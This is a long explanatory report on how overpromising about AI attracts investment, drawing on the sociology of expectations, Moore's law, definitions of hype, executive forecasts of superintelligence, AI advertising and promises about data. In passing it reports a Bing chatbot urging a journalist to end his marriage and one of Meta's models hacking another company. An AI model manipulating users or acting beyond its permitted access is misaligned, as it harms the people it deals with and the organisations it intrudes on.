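# Overpromising about AI: how claims attract investment and steer technology

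## What a promise about technology does

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI), and the people who fund, study and sell it, make public claims about what it will soon be able to do. Investors, governments and engineers act on those claims, often years before anyone can check them. Some claims come true, some fail, and some are too vague to settle. A promissory narrative is an account of a future technology that invites others to commit money, work or support now. An overpromise is a claim about future performance that is stronger than the evidence supported at the time.

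In early 2026 Elon Musk, founder of the AI company xAI, told Laurence Fink, head of the asset manager BlackRock, that AI might be "smarter than any human by the end of this year", or in 2027 at the latest. Musk added that it would probably be smarter than all of humanity combined by 2030 or 2031. Hendrix (2026) played the clip to open *How to Study the Phenomenon of Tech Hype*, a podcast discussion with three people who study such claims.

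Nobody could check Musk's forecast when he made it, but many people had to act anyway. A fund manager has to decide now whether to hold shares in AI companies. Andreu Belsunces Gonçalves, a sociologist and one of the guests, described venture capitalists as bridges that carry money from banks and pension funds to start-ups. Another guest, the political scientist Jascha Bareis, pointed to journalists, who know that a big statement from an executive brings clicks. Legislators have to choose whether to write rules for a technology that may, on Musk's schedule, arrive before the rules do. None of the speakers traced a particular investment to this remark, which would be hard to do, but people typically commit money and work before a forecast like this can be checked.

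### The sociology of expectations

The sociology of expectations studies how statements about future technology affect the present, whether or not they come true. An early landmark, van Lente's doctoral thesis *Promising technology* (1993), argued that statements of expectation protect some activities and even create a demand for them. Van Lente traced this at three scales. At the chemical company AKZO, expectations shielded a single research project and shaped its agenda. In membrane technology, a social world formed around what was still only a possibility. The third case, the worldwide race for high-definition television, illustrates a broader faith in technology in Western culture. In each case people turned promises into requirements, a process that van Lente called the promise-requirement cycle.

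Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, explained that promises about a technology matter most at the start because somebody has to keep paying for a product before it reaches the market, when nobody has yet demonstrated its value. By then, scholars in the field had formed the Expectations Network. Its members held that early hype often far exceeds what follows, but that expectations are still decisive for a technology's success or failure. Borup, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *The sociology of expectations in science and technology*, introduced the subject to readers of a journal on technology strategy.

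Van Lente returned to the subject in *Navigating foresight in a sea of expectations* (2012). Later writers credit this paper with listing three functions of a promise: legitimacy, direction and coordination.

A widely shared promise gives its backers legitimacy, or permission to continue. Executives can point to it when they ask shareholders to put up with losses, and researchers can do the same when they ask critics for patience. A promise also gives engineers direction. At an early stage they face many possible paths and have little evidence for choosing among them, and a shared promise marks some as worth trying. It also helps people who do not work for one another coordinate. A chipmaker, an electricity supplier and a builder of data centers can each plan for the same expected demand without meeting. However, people who accept money on the strength of a promise will later have to show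 results.

### Moore's law

A statement is performative when it helps bring about what it describes. The standard example in technology is Moore's law, the forecast that the number of components on a computer chip will double every year or two.

*Establishing Moore's Law* (Mollick, 2006) traces the law to a 1965 analysis of cost by Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Fairchild Semiconductor and later of Intel. Putting more components on a chip lowers the cost of each one, because they share the expense of the same silicon. But larger chips are more likely to contain a flaw that ruins them. The cost per component therefore follows a U-shaped curve, with the cheapest design at the bottom. Moore plotted the bottom of the curve for several years, five points in all, and found that the number of components that minimized the cost of each one was doubling annually. He extended the line for ten years,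 a roughly thousandfold increase, and predicted 65,000 components by 1975. The forecast proved quite accurate.

Moore's law was also a sales argument from the beginning. According to the Computer History Museum, Moore's paper started as an internal document meant to encourage Fairchild's customers to design their computers around the most advanced chips. *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020), a business history of Fairchild and Intel, reports that Moore and close associates later promoted the law throughout the industry, because Intel could keep to the schedule only if other companies developed the necessary materials and equipment. They also set up national and international roadmaps, documents that fixed the direction and pace of the work.

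Moore's forecast probably did not start to cause the progress it described right away. In 1975 Moore slowed the predicted rate to a doubling every two years, and he later told Mollick that nobody had been planning a business around that revision. Mollick dates the change to the following decade and credits much of it to Japanese competition. Until then, if a few American manufacturers fell behind schedule, the whole generation of chips was late. That changed with the 64K memory chip. American firms tried to include techniques meant for the next generation and ran into delays, while Japanese firms improved their existing designs, released the chip on the expected date, and beat most of their American rivals by almost two years. The cost of making memory chips falls quickly as volume rises, so latecomers had high costs but had to match low prices. Falling behind the predicted rate was therefore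 too expensive, and trying to jump ahead of it was too risky. The doubling time settled at about 26 months.

The historian Cyrus Mody, in IEEE Spectrum's *What Kind of Thing Is Moore's Law?*, explains why an industry would want such a target. Chipmaking consists of many interdependent steps, handled by different organizations that must all plan long before the chip exists and cannot see everything the others are doing. A common schedule gives each of them a target, and each keeps to it because it believes the others will. Mody calls Moore's Law "an engine, not a camera", a phrase he borrows from the sociologist Donald MacKenzie, who used it to describe economics.

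Not everyone accepts this. Mody reports the writer Kevin Kelly's view that the trend lies in the materials themselves, so people could do little to speed it up and perhaps not much to slow it down. Bits&Chips' *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future* presents a similar argument, that even aliens in a distant galaxy would have found their costs falling exponentially. But under that argument the pace might still depend on the society, and the pace is what the performative account tries to explain. The 64K episode favors the performative account, since American and Japanese engineers faced the same physics and finished almost two years apart. It does not show that belief was the only cause. Competition punished late firms, though the shared expectation determined which firms counted as late. The standard method of etching circuits also kept improving for longer than the industry had expected.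 If it had failed in the mid-1980s, as many firms thought it would, agreeing on a schedule would not have enabled them to etch the smaller circuits.

### Why investment needs stories

Unlike Moore, investors in a new technology often have no past trend to extrapolate. The sociologist Jens Beckert has built a theory about this problem.

A casino faces risk, because it does not know where the ball will land but knows the odds and can multiply each payout by its probability. An investor in a company whose product, customers and rivals do not exist yet faces uncertainty, because there are no such odds. Beckert concludes in *Imagined Futures* that expectations in this situation "cannot be probabilistic assessments of future states of the world" (quoted in Carrigan 2019, *The sociology of expectations (and platform imaginaries)*). They are interpretations of how the future might look and what would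 cause it. Beckert calls them fictional expectations, though "fictional" does not mean false. A revenue forecast for 2031 is one example. An investor who holds such an expectation acts as if the imagined future were going to happen, because no one can act without some picture of the future.

Beckert (2021), in *The Firm as an Engine of Imagination*, applies the idea to companies, which use imagined futures to justify decisions, coordinate activities, manage stakeholders and compete with one another. Carrigan (2019), in *The consequences of our expectations*, summarizes the effects listed in the earlier book. They overlap a good deal with van Lente's three functions, but also include distributing resources. If investors have to choose among stories, they fund the people whose stories they believe and may pass over a rival with a better machine but a duller story.

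Investors and researchers often put probabilities on AI milestones, which might seem to count against Beckert's theory, but their numbers are far apart. One example is artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. Thais (2024), in *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures*, notes that the field has no agreed scientific definition of AGI and that researchers hold extremely varied opinions about how near it is. A defender of Beckert could say that each number expresses a story about how AI will develop, which seems right for forecasts this uncertain but less convincing for a chip due next year. The theory explains why investors need some story, but not why they should accept an exaggerated one.

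### What counts as hype

The usual word for exaggerated stories is "hype", and scholars use it for quite different things.

Thais defines AI hype as claims about performance or capability that lack empirical or rigorous theoretical support. Empirical support means properly designed, reproducible research whose results hold outside the original experiment, along with a precise description of what the system did. For example, a high score on a multiple-choice test is not enough to show that a model understands language.

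In *Ask Me Anything*, Bareis (2026) defines hype as a social dynamic in which people emotionally stage and circulate an implausible, opportunistically exaggerated promise. One person cannot produce hype alone, because an audience has to spread it. Bareis studied the websites of six chatbots, statements by prominent technology figures, and *New York Times* articles from November 2022 to August 2024.

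In *After Hype*, Pollock and Williams (2026) write that hype has become "a structured practice and even a business in its own right". They study how people make, manage and use it in technology markets.

Blix criticizes the whole idea of hype in *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us*, and defines it as a promise that an AI tool can or soon will do something that it can't or won't.

Musk's remark to Fink shows how much these accounts differ. By Thais's standard, it was hype as soon as Musk said it, even if nobody had heard it, because no reproducible study had shown such a system. For Bareis, it becomes hype only if reporters and investors pass it on, it was implausible, and it served somebody's interests. A reader of Pollock and Williams would ask who arranged the conversation, who turned the remark into a market forecast and who sold the forecast, and would treat the truth of the remark as secondary.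 On Blix's definition, nobody can judge the remark yet, because it was not hype if the machine arrives on time.

Thais's definition is the most useful of the four for judging a single claim, but it is too strict for forecasts, because no experiment can demonstrate future performance. Moore's forecast from five data points would fail its test too. Bareis, and Pollock and Williams, better explain what happens after a claim is made, when many people repeat it. So it makes sense to keep the word "hype" for the collective rise in attention and expectation that exaggerated promises feed, and to judge each individual claim by whether it overpromises.

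### The test for an overpromise

This report counts a claim as an overpromise if it was stronger than the evidence when the speaker made it, regardless of the speaker's motives or what happened later.

Calling a claim an overpromise, unlike calling it a lie, implies nothing about the speaker's motives. Liars believe that what they say is false. Thais gives the example of the Chinese company Baidu, which cheated on a well-known image-recognition benchmark to try to exaggerate performance in its marketing. Many people who overpromise believe every word. Others may not care whether their claims are true, and Bareis calls such claims "bullshit", a term borrowed from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. Bareis thinks this describes the people who drive hype better than lying does. That may be right, but the study's evidence consists of websites, posts, interviews and newspaper articles, which can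 show that a claim went beyond the evidence for it but are much weaker evidence of what the speaker cared about.

Judging a claim by its basis rather than its outcome separates an overpromise from an honest forecast that failed. In 1975, for example, Moore knew that a new kind of memory chip was in development and expected it to use the available space almost perfectly. He predicted that progress would slow around 1980, once designers had no more space to save. But the new chips failed because they were sensitive to natural background radiation. Progress slowed almost immediately, so the predicted component counts were too high. Still, Moore had based his forecast on good knowledge of what the industry was building.

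In the opposite case, a claim goes beyond its evidence and still comes true. Moore's 1965 forecast is a borderline example, because he projected ten years ahead from only five data points but called the longer-term rate "a bit more uncertain". Robert Noyce, Moore's partner at Intel, is a clearer example. He reprinted Moore's graph in two popular articles in 1977. Moore had plotted only chips close to the limit of what was possible, and had left out 1965 to 1968, when no chip came close. Noyce's version dropped that qualification, so readers saw nearly twenty years of unbroken growth. Mollick finds strong circumstantial evidence that these articles created the popular belief in Moore's law. Firms later planned around that belief and helped to make it true. The outcome is therefore a poor test of whether a performative claim went beyond its evidence, because the claim can help bring that outcome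 about.

The test can be hard to apply. Speakers may know things that the public does not, so an outsider who calls a claim an overpromise may have to take it back. The last point on Moore's 1965 graph, for example, was a product that Fairchild had not yet released. Vague claims are also hard to judge. Hirsch-Kreinsen and Krokowski (2024), in *Promises and Myths of Artificial Intelligence*, complain that many promises about AI are impossible to test. They have a point, but their own forecast that AI will probably develop incrementally, "sometimes faster than before", would be hard to test too. Sceptics have to meet the same standard as executives. Thais judged in 2024 that the limitations of language models made them "perhaps of limited practical utility". That judgment is now out of date, but it was not an overclaim, because it was a hedged reading of published results.

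Musk based his prediction to Fink on the rate at which AI is progressing. Moore also argued from a rate of progress, but his line plotted something that anyone could count in 1975, whereas Musk gave no measure of "smarter than any human". His 2026 date is hard to fault because he said "might". He was firmer about 2027 as the outer limit. Judged by the reason he gave in the clip, that was an overpromise, and it would remain one even if such a machine appeared in time.

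## How executives construct a promise about AI

Musk made his forecast to Fink in conversation, but many promises about AI reach the public in a more polished form, on product pages, in advertisements and in essays that chief executives publish under their own names. Researchers often treat these texts as strategic communication, which an organization plans in order to get people to do something. They study what the writers emphasize, what they leave out and what they want from the reader.

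### How ChatGPT got its reputation

To explain why ChatGPT caused such a sensation, Bareis read chatbot websites, statements by prominent technology figures and articles in the *New York Times*. The websites were those of ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini, Meta AI, IBM's watsonx and Mistral's Le Chat, and Bareis used old copies in the Internet Archive to see how their wording had changed. The statements came from 17 people who tend to refer to one another, among them Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. Keyword searches of the newspaper returned more than 800 results, which Bareis narrowed by hand to 86 articles. Bareis then grouped the recurring metaphors, motifs and stories into four building blocks.

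Bareis calls one of these "strategic ignorance". Companies presented chatbots as sources of knowledge and did little to explain how they work. In 2023 ChatGPT's landing page invited visitors to "Ask me anything", and Meta's had a similar invitation. A language model writes by predicting which words are likely to come next, and the early ChatGPT could not look anything up, so it often produced fluent falsehoods. Visitors could hardly have guessed this from the invitation. Bareis also argues that such a system does not understand what it writes. Researchers dispute that, but the criticism of the landing pages does not depend on it. A more serious problem is that the pages for Gemini, watsonx and Le Chat were more sober, as Bareis admits in a note, so at most half of the companies fit the description.

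Bareis calls stories that made chatbots seem uncanny "the weird and eerie." Three days after ChatGPT's release, Musk wrote that it was "scary good" and that "dangerously strong AI" was not far away. In February 2023 the *Times* journalist Kevin Roose published a conversation in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot told him his marriage was unhappy and urged him to end it. The conversation was poor publicity, but it made the product seem powerful and almost human.

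Another building block is "the battle", in which technology giants race to overtake one another. The *Times* ran a long article headlined "Inside the A.I. Arms Race That Changed Silicon Valley Forever". Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told the newspaper that he was sometimes concerned when people used the word "race". Bareis concludes that the newspaper used the metaphor more than the chief executives did.

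"Crossing the line of the normal" means presenting AI as either salvation or apocalypse. Altman wrote in February 2023 that the transition to superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human abilities, was perhaps "the most important—and hopeful, and scary—project in human history". A month later, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute asked whether humanity should risk losing "control of our civilization". Bareis objects that both portrayals crowded out ordinary political questions, such as who owns the models and the data.

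Executives therefore contributed only part of the story, through landing pages and grand statements. Journalists supplied much of the battle theme and the most famous uncanny episode. Bareis shows convincingly that these themes were circulating, but not how common they were, because the final sample consists of articles that focused on what chatbots can do, and Bareis does not count how many of them contain each theme. The study also did not measure how readers reacted.

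### Deep hype

A promise of AGI is much harder to test than the claims on ChatGPT's landing page, which anyone could check by using the product the same day. In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) calls this kind of promise "deep hype". Its backers keep promising for years that AGI will transform civilization, but they place the transformation in an undefined future, so the promise is nearly impossible to verify in the present.

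If a company promises software that will complete tax returns without errors by next April, its customers can check the returns for errors in April. If it promises AGI and then announces success, nobody can settle whether it has succeeded, because people disagree about how general a "general" intelligence has to be. If it has nothing to announce, it can say that AGI is still on the way and that the work so far has brought it closer. Ordinary hype relies on the feeling that an opportunity is about to close, and attention drops when the results disappoint. Deep hype, such as the promise of AGI, has no such moment of disappointment, so investment and attention can continue.

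Promises are also easier to sustain when a technology has vague or general uses. Belsunces Gonçalves contrasts such technologies with narrow ones such as insulin. If a narrow technology fails at its one task, its promoters have trouble recovering, whereas promoters of a general technology can move on to another use.

Belsunces Gonçalves lists nine kinds of uncertainty that sustain deep hype, using statements and documents from people who lead or promote work on AGI. Four concern the technology itself: what AGI is, what people would use it for, when it will arrive and how it would make money. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has spoken of using it to cure terrible diseases, find new sources of energy and colonize the galaxy. Altman wrote in September 2024 that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away. A month later Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said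 that powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026, or much later. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed to define AGI by profits of at least $100 billion.

The other five concern consequences: who would govern AGI, how it would affect jobs and prices, which country would dominate, whether humanity would survive, and what people today owe to future generations. Uncertainty about consequences can become a reason to act. Someone who doubts that AGI is near may still support a large investment in case China builds it first. Belsunces Gonçalves cites Stargate, a $500 billion plan for AI infrastructure that President Trump endorsed, as an example. The investor Marc Andreessen made a moral version of the argument in 2023, writing that slowing AI down would cause deaths.

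This account explains how a promise can last for decades without being kept, but it overemphasizes the undefined future. Several of the forecasts it relies on have dates. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, estimated in 2011 that there was a 50% chance of AGI by 2028, and Hassabis has said that it will begin to happen in 2030. According to Fortune (2025), Altman wrote in his June 2025 blog post "The Gentle Singularity" that 2026 would likely bring systems that "can figure out novel insights", and that useful robots might follow in 2027. The years are clearer than the events, because people could argue for a long time about whether an insight is novel.

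Belsunces Gonçalves also writes that changes in the forecasts often reflect funding cycles. That may be true, but the paper does not compare the dates of the forecasts with the dates of funding rounds, and honest forecasters would disagree about AGI too. Belsunces Gonçalves treats the feasibility of AGI as an open controversy in some passages, but in another calls AGI "not technically feasible". The theory only requires that people cannot check the promise now, so it does not depend on AGI being infeasible.

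### What the advertisements promise

Chief executives of large technology companies have big advertising, marketing and public relations teams to help promote their promises, and Google and Meta also own platforms where much of the publicity circulates. Companies often release AI tools in beta, an unfinished trial version that lets users find faults and also gets them talking about the product. When OpenAI launched GPT-3, a language model that preceded ChatGPT, in 2020, few people had access to it and the excitement was brief. Anyone could try ChatGPT in 2022, and its users produced much of the publicity.

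Zhu, Yao and Lupetti (2026), in *Unveiling Hype Patterns in AI Advertising*, examined what companies say when they control the whole message. They chose 29 generative AI products that designers and other creative workers might use, and collected 53 promotional videos from YouTube, mostly from the companies' own channels. The videos came out between August 2022 and July 2024. They divided the videos into 248 segments, labeled the words and images in each, and gradually merged the labels into six patterns of hype. A single video could contain several patterns.

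| Pattern | Videos (of 53) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Mystify AI | 50 | Features with names such as "magic video" |
| Democratise AI | 23 | An offer to "let AI do the rest" |
| Prophesy AI | 16 | A description of products as "tools for tomorrow" |
| Anthropomorphise AI | 15 | Calling the product a "companion" or "muse" |
| AI washing | 11 | Using ChatGPT's name as a mark of quality |
| Fearmongering | 8 | A story in which the product rescues staff from a deadline |

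Some of the techniques are familiar from other advertising. One video paired the slogan "the best Windows ever" with a disclaimer, in tiny, pale type, that the screens were simulated. Another listed technical specifications but used sped-up footage without telling viewers, which made the tool look faster than it was.

Zhu and colleagues classed 50 of 53 videos as mystifying, partly because of how they defined the category. They counted a video as mystifying if it left out risks or legal compliance, and only eight videos mentioned compliance or safety. They acknowledge that this is why the number is so high. Advertisements for cars and shampoo also leave out a great deal, and the study has no comparison group to show whether AI companies are worse. The researchers agreed on the categories by discussion, so another team might have drawn them differently. They also found good practice, with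 17 videos explaining technical details and most mixing hype with accurate information.

The low count for prophecy may be more informative. Fewer than a third of the videos promised a transformed future or promoted unfinished features as breakthroughs. An advertiser with a product to sell can exaggerate what that product does today. Larger promises about the future tend to come from chief executives, who also have to justify spending on products that do not exist yet.

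### A worked example

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, made one of these larger promises in *The Future is for Everyone* on August 10, 2026. Readers can analyze the promise by asking what AI will be able to do, when, on what conditions, for whose benefit, and what they should do about it.

The claimed ability is "superintelligence beyond human capacity". Zuckerberg wrote that people would use it to make discoveries, build businesses, express ideas, learn, and improve their health. Osmonbekov (2026) reported that elsewhere in the essay Zuckerberg imagined an agent working "24/7 on your behalf" to help people sleep, train and bake. These are very different achievements. Meta could deliver a good household assistant and say it had kept its promise, even if the assistant never discovered anything.

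The promised date is "in the next few years". Zuckerberg had been similarly vague a year earlier. In his July 2025 letter, *Personal Superintelligence*, he wrote that superintelligence was "now in sight", as VentureBeat reported, and called the rest of the decade the likely "decisive period" for determining the technology's path (Zuckerberg, 2025). None of these phrases gives a specific year by which readers could judge him wrong. But "the next few years" will eventually pass, so the promise is not quite deep hype. If there is still no superintelligence in the mid-2030s, it will be fair to say that the forecast failed.

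Zuckerberg put no conditions on the arrival of superintelligence, writing that people "will be able to use" it. In his account, the benefits depend on whether a few institutions control the technology or everyone has access to it. A reader who accepts this framing will argue about who should have superintelligence and may never ask whether it is coming.

Zuckerberg promises that everyone will benefit. Meta would also gain, and in his 2025 letter he wrote that the company had the resources to build the necessary infrastructure and could deliver the technology to billions of people. He was less direct about Meta's business in his 2026 essay. PPC Land, an advertising trade publication, counted 23 uses of "balance of power" in the essay and none of "advertising", although Meta's quarterly advertising revenue was $59.36 billion.

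Zuckerberg asked readers to adopt a philosophy based on individual empowerment, invention and a balance of power. He also called on the United States to compete with China and to prevent "government tyranny" over AI, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta pushes global AI vision amid race with OpenAI, Anthropic and China* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg announces $1 billion data center fund* (2026) noted that he defended massive investment in infrastructure, which is a message for shareholders as much as for the public.

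Zuckerberg's reasons support some parts of the promise better than others. In the opening passage, he argued that people feared earlier technologies but ended up sharing more prosperity, health and freedom. That is relevant to who will benefit from superintelligence, but not to whether it will exist within a few years. He did give a reason to expect it in the 2025 letter, writing that Meta had seen "glimpses" of its systems improving themselves, slowly but undeniably. He did not say in that passage how large the improvement was. Judged by these reasons, the date was an overpromise, though Meta may have had better unpublished evidence.

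### Strategy and sincerity

Analyzing a promise this way can show what the writer asks for and how well they supported it. Many critics go further and infer why the writer made it. 404 Media's *Mark Zuckerberg Posts Deranged 6,500-Word Essay About Giving Everyone AI Superintelligence* asserted that Zuckerberg publishes such essays to serve his company. In Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000's *Manifesting the End of Tech Bro Manifestos* (2026), the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna read his essay and one by Bill Gates in search of their "core motivations". Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) was more careful, saying that many of Altman's statements sounded like "pitches" but might be genuine beliefs.

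Zuckerberg's essay was part of a planned campaign. Meta published it in eight languages, two weeks after the *Wall Street Journal* ran his article *The AI Future Is for Everyone* (Zuckerberg, 2026), which had almost the same title. But people also plan how to present things they believe, so the planning is not evidence that he was insincere.

*Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) reports that the essay appeared days after one of Meta's models hacked another company. The *Wall Street Journal* article suggests that Zuckerberg was already working on the theme before the incident, which is evidence against reading the essay as an attempt to change the subject.

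Bareis's view that people who drive hype do not care about the truth has the same weakness. The study's sample includes Altman and Musk, who had AI companies to fund, but also Harari, a historian who was not selling a chatbot and who warned in the *Times* that "If We Don't Master A.I., It Will Master Us". If people with such different interests use similar language, the language is poor evidence of their motives. Bareis also advises critics to challenge a speaker's authority rather than argue about whether the claims are plausible, since any argument brings more attention. This advice is risky because someone who does not care about the truth can still be right.

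There is some evidence of sincere belief, though it varies in quality. Altman said on a podcast in July 2026 that "we are now, like, in the singularity", the point at which technology exceeds human abilities. In *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*, Riemer and Peter (2026), who think he is wrong, quote him as adding, "I've been waiting for this my whole life". The remark is weak evidence, because he could have said it to promote AI whether or not he believed it.

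Older forecasts are better evidence of what forecasters believe, because they predate the investment boom that followed ChatGPT. The futurist Ray Kurzweil predicted in 2005 that AI would reach human level around 2029 (Fortune, 2026). Legg's estimate dates from 2011, though by then he already had a young company to fund. These forecasts show that some people in the field expected human-level AI long before predicting it was profitable, but they do not show what Altman or Zuckerberg believes.

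Spending also gives some evidence of what executives believe. By the summer of 2025, Meta was offering AI researchers pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, according to VentureBeat. These offers suggest that Meta's leaders thought AI still had much to achieve. But they could have justified the money by expecting better products and stronger competitors, without believing in superintelligence.

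Overpromising may often be both strategic and sincere. Belsunces Gonçalves writes that venture capitalists explicitly encourage entrepreneurs to overpromise. Some entrepreneurs presumably do so cynically. But if investors prefer the most confident founders, they will also fund many who believe their own exaggerations, so overpromises would keep coming even if nobody lied.

Better evidence could settle individual cases. A researcher could collect every dated forecast by one executive and check whether the dates move closer before funding rounds and further away afterwards. That pattern would suggest strategy, particularly if technical progress did not explain it. A researcher could also compare what an executive tells different audiences. Belsunces Gonçalves points out that Altman has assured investors that the returns will come, but has also said that after AGI the world "mostly goes on in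 mostly the same way". These statements are compatible, however, since investors can make a lot of money in a world that looks much the same. Giving different audiences different dates for the same event would be a clearer sign of strategy.

Anonymous surveys of staff could show whether the people closest to the technology share the public forecasts. But they would not reveal what the chief executive thinks, and people who doubt a company's mission may be less likely to work there. The strongest evidence would be the forecasts a company uses for its own decisions. If Zuckerberg promised superintelligence within a few years while Meta budgeted as if it were decades away, it would be hard to call the promise sincere. If Meta budgeted for the same date, he probably meant it, even if his reasons were weak. Companies rarely publish their internal forecasts and budgets, so outsiders usually see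 them only when a court orders their release.

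## Promises about the value of data

People who make promises about data usually have the data already but lack a use for it, whereas Zuckerberg promised a machine that nobody had built yet. A hospital keeps records to treat its patients, and a website keeps its users' posts so that other people can read them. If someone suggests that this data could predict disease or train an AI system, managers may start to value it for uses that nobody has found yet.

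Collecting data before knowing how it will be used can be reasonable. Storing data is cheap, it can be reused without wearing out, and a hospital cannot go back and record what it missed ten years ago. Denmark's population registers, which officials built largely to run public services, show how useful such data can become. In 2002 researchers used them to compare autism rates among more than 500,000 children, and found no higher risk in those vaccinated against measles, mumps and rubella. Most collections of data have not produced a similar success, but their owners still have to put a value on them.

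### Why data is hard to price

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes valuing data by what it would cost to rebuild, what a buyer would pay for it, or how much income it will bring in. Market prices are scarce, and what a buyer will pay depends on what else that buyer owns. Investors care most about income, but nobody can forecast income from a use that nobody has thought of. Even when the use is known, it is hard to separate the data's contribution from that of the software, the engineers and the brand.

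Valuing data is also a circular problem, because traders need values to start a market but values are hard to establish without one (*Pricing the Unpriced Asset*, 2026). Oderinwale and Kazlauskas (2025), in *The Economics of AI Training Data*, add that buyers cannot judge data without examining it, and that anyone who examines it can copy it. Sellers of good data therefore struggle to prove its quality.

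Accounting rules give investors little help in valuing a company's data. A company can list an intangible asset on its balance sheet only if the asset is identifiable, the company controls it, and its cost can be measured reliably. Auditors generally think that data a company generates itself fails all three tests. Data acquired in a takeover can be listed because the buyer has paid for it, so a company's accounts can include a database it bought but omit a much larger one it built.

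### What technology companies tell investors

In 2011 the World Economic Forum called personal data a "new asset class". In Duke University's *What Kind of Asset is Our Digital Personal Data?* (2021), Birch, Cochrane and Ward summarized their research, which looked for this asset in the accounts of large technology companies. Intangible assets made up about 30% of all assets at the 200 largest US corporations, but less than 10% at Amazon and Google and 15% at Facebook. Accounting rules help explain the low shares, because they keep data a company generates itself off its balance sheet, however valuable the data is.

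Birch and colleagues examined about ten years of earnings calls, in which executives present their latest results and financial analysts ask questions. They found that hardly anyone used the phrase "personal data". Analysts asked about "monetization", and they wanted companies to monetize users. The researchers conclude that companies and investors treat users, rather than personal data, as the asset.

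Treating something as an asset means controlling it and expecting income from it. Companies cannot legally own personal data, so they control it indirectly. They decide what counts as a user, measure what users do, keep them within a set of connected products, and obtain rights to the data through terms of service. They earn money from advertising, subscriptions or fees. An investor can estimate this income by multiplying the number of users by the revenue from each, but cannot do the same for records with no known use. However, bots and click farms can inflate the number of users.

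Executives had good reasons to avoid the words "personal data" in public and may have discussed it under other names, which weakens the researchers' evidence. Still, analysts can ask about anything they think will affect profits, and they apparently did not ask about personal data.

### Selling hidden value

In late 2015 the sociologist David Beer read the websites of 34 companies that sell data analytics, meaning software and services for finding patterns in data. In *Envisioning the power of data analytics*, Beer reports that the companies presented their products as fast, easy to use, revealing, all-seeing, predictive and smart. One advertised a search of a "Trillion rows in 3 seconds". Others offered to uncover "hidden" value, including a potential "gold mine", in data that customers already had, and one promised to let them "see around corners and into the future". In *The data analytics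 industry and the promises of real-time knowing*, Beer (2017) argues that the emphasis on speed appealed to organizations afraid of falling behind.

Some of these claims are much easier to check than others. A customer can time a search of a trillion rows, but one who finds nothing valuable cannot tell whether the data was worthless, the software missed something, or the useful data had not been collected yet. The seller can always recommend collecting more. Beer argues that such promises push organizations to use data in new places. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from the sellers' websites, so it does not show which promises customers believed.

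Elish and Boyd (2017), in *Situating Methods in the Magic of Big Data and Artificial Intelligence*, criticize "blind faith" in data-driven technology and the myths that make it seem magical. They put the argument to a wider audience in New America's *Don’t Believe Every AI You See* (2018), writing that companies such as IBM, Google and Amazon sell products through media spectacle. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, and Google's AlphaGo later beat a champion at the board game Go. Viewers who see a machine win such a game may assume that it could do other work that takes intelligence. They do not see the people who chose the data and decided what would count as success. Elish and Boyd want practitioners to explain those choices, along with the strengths and weaknesses of their methods. They describe AI as built for one task, which fit what companies were selling at the time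 but no longer fits the best language models.

*How Modes of Myth-Making Affect the Particulars of DS/ML Adoption in Industry* explains that people have to simplify a practical problem before they can apply the methods behind AlphaGo Zero, a later version of the Go program AlphaGo. The problem must be simple enough for a computer to simulate it and score each attempt. Most promotional material leaves this work out because a ready-made capability is easier to sell to business customers.

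### Data as a reason to wait

Governments make promises about data too. Denmark gives every resident an identity number that links medical, housing, income and education records. In *Data as promise*, Hoeyer (2019) studied plans to use such records for personalized medicine, which tailors treatment and prevention to a person's genes and other characteristics. Hoeyer read policy papers, attended more than 20 conferences and meetings, and interviewed 21 clinicians and data analysts.

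In 2013 the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, described Danish health data as a "goldmine" that was only partly exploited. The consultancy Deloitte then recommended centralizing the data so that health services could act on "knowledge about what works". Hoeyer found that advocates did not hold their own plans to that standard. Speakers at conference after conference showed a chart stating that 75% of cancer patients and 43% of diabetes patients got no benefit from drugs. Hoeyer traced the numbers through a 2013 report by the US Food and Drug Administration to a 2001 article, which listed response rates to one major drug for each disease without explaining the method. The American report turned these into percentages of patients for whom "drugs are ineffective", and the Danish version changed the wording again, to patients who got no benefit. Hoeyer suggested to a politician's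 speechwriter that they stop using the chart, but she objected that "it illustrates the problem so well".

The Danish authorities gave a National Genome Centre 100 million kroner for 2017 to 2020, and the Novo Nordisk Foundation gave it 1 billion kroner ($149 million) in 2018, although the project plan contained few details.

Hoeyer calls data collected on these terms "promissory data". Officials who have no answer to rising health costs can announce that they are collecting data, and put off other action until they have enough. They can also start an unproven program immediately, on the grounds that the data will later show whether it worked. For example, the government planned health checks for people whom data analysis identified as high-risk, although existing studies mostly found that advice on changing behavior had little effect.

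Hoeyer shows convincingly that advocates of evidence relied on a chart that had almost no evidence behind it. The argument that officials postpone action while they wait for data is weaker, because Hoeyer does not identify a measure that they were ready to adopt and then shelved for this reason. Hoeyer also accepts that there may be valid scientific arguments for large data projects.

### IBM's Watson Health

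IBM made a similar promise about health data. Its question-answering computer system, Watson, beat two champions of the television quiz show *Jeopardy!* in February 2011. IBM then promoted Watson as an adviser to doctors, who cannot read every new study or compare each patient with millions of others. In April 2015 the company set up Watson Health to combine health records and use Watson to find insights in them. It then spent about $4 billion in less than a year on acquisitions to obtain the data.

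| Date announced | Deal | Price | What changed hands |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2015 | IBM buys Explorys and Phytel | Undisclosed | Clinical data on about 50 million patients; software for managing care |
| August 2015 | IBM buys Merge Healthcare | $1 billion | Software for medical images |
| February 2016 | IBM buys Truven Health Analytics | $2.6 billion | Data on the cost and treatment of about 200 million patients |
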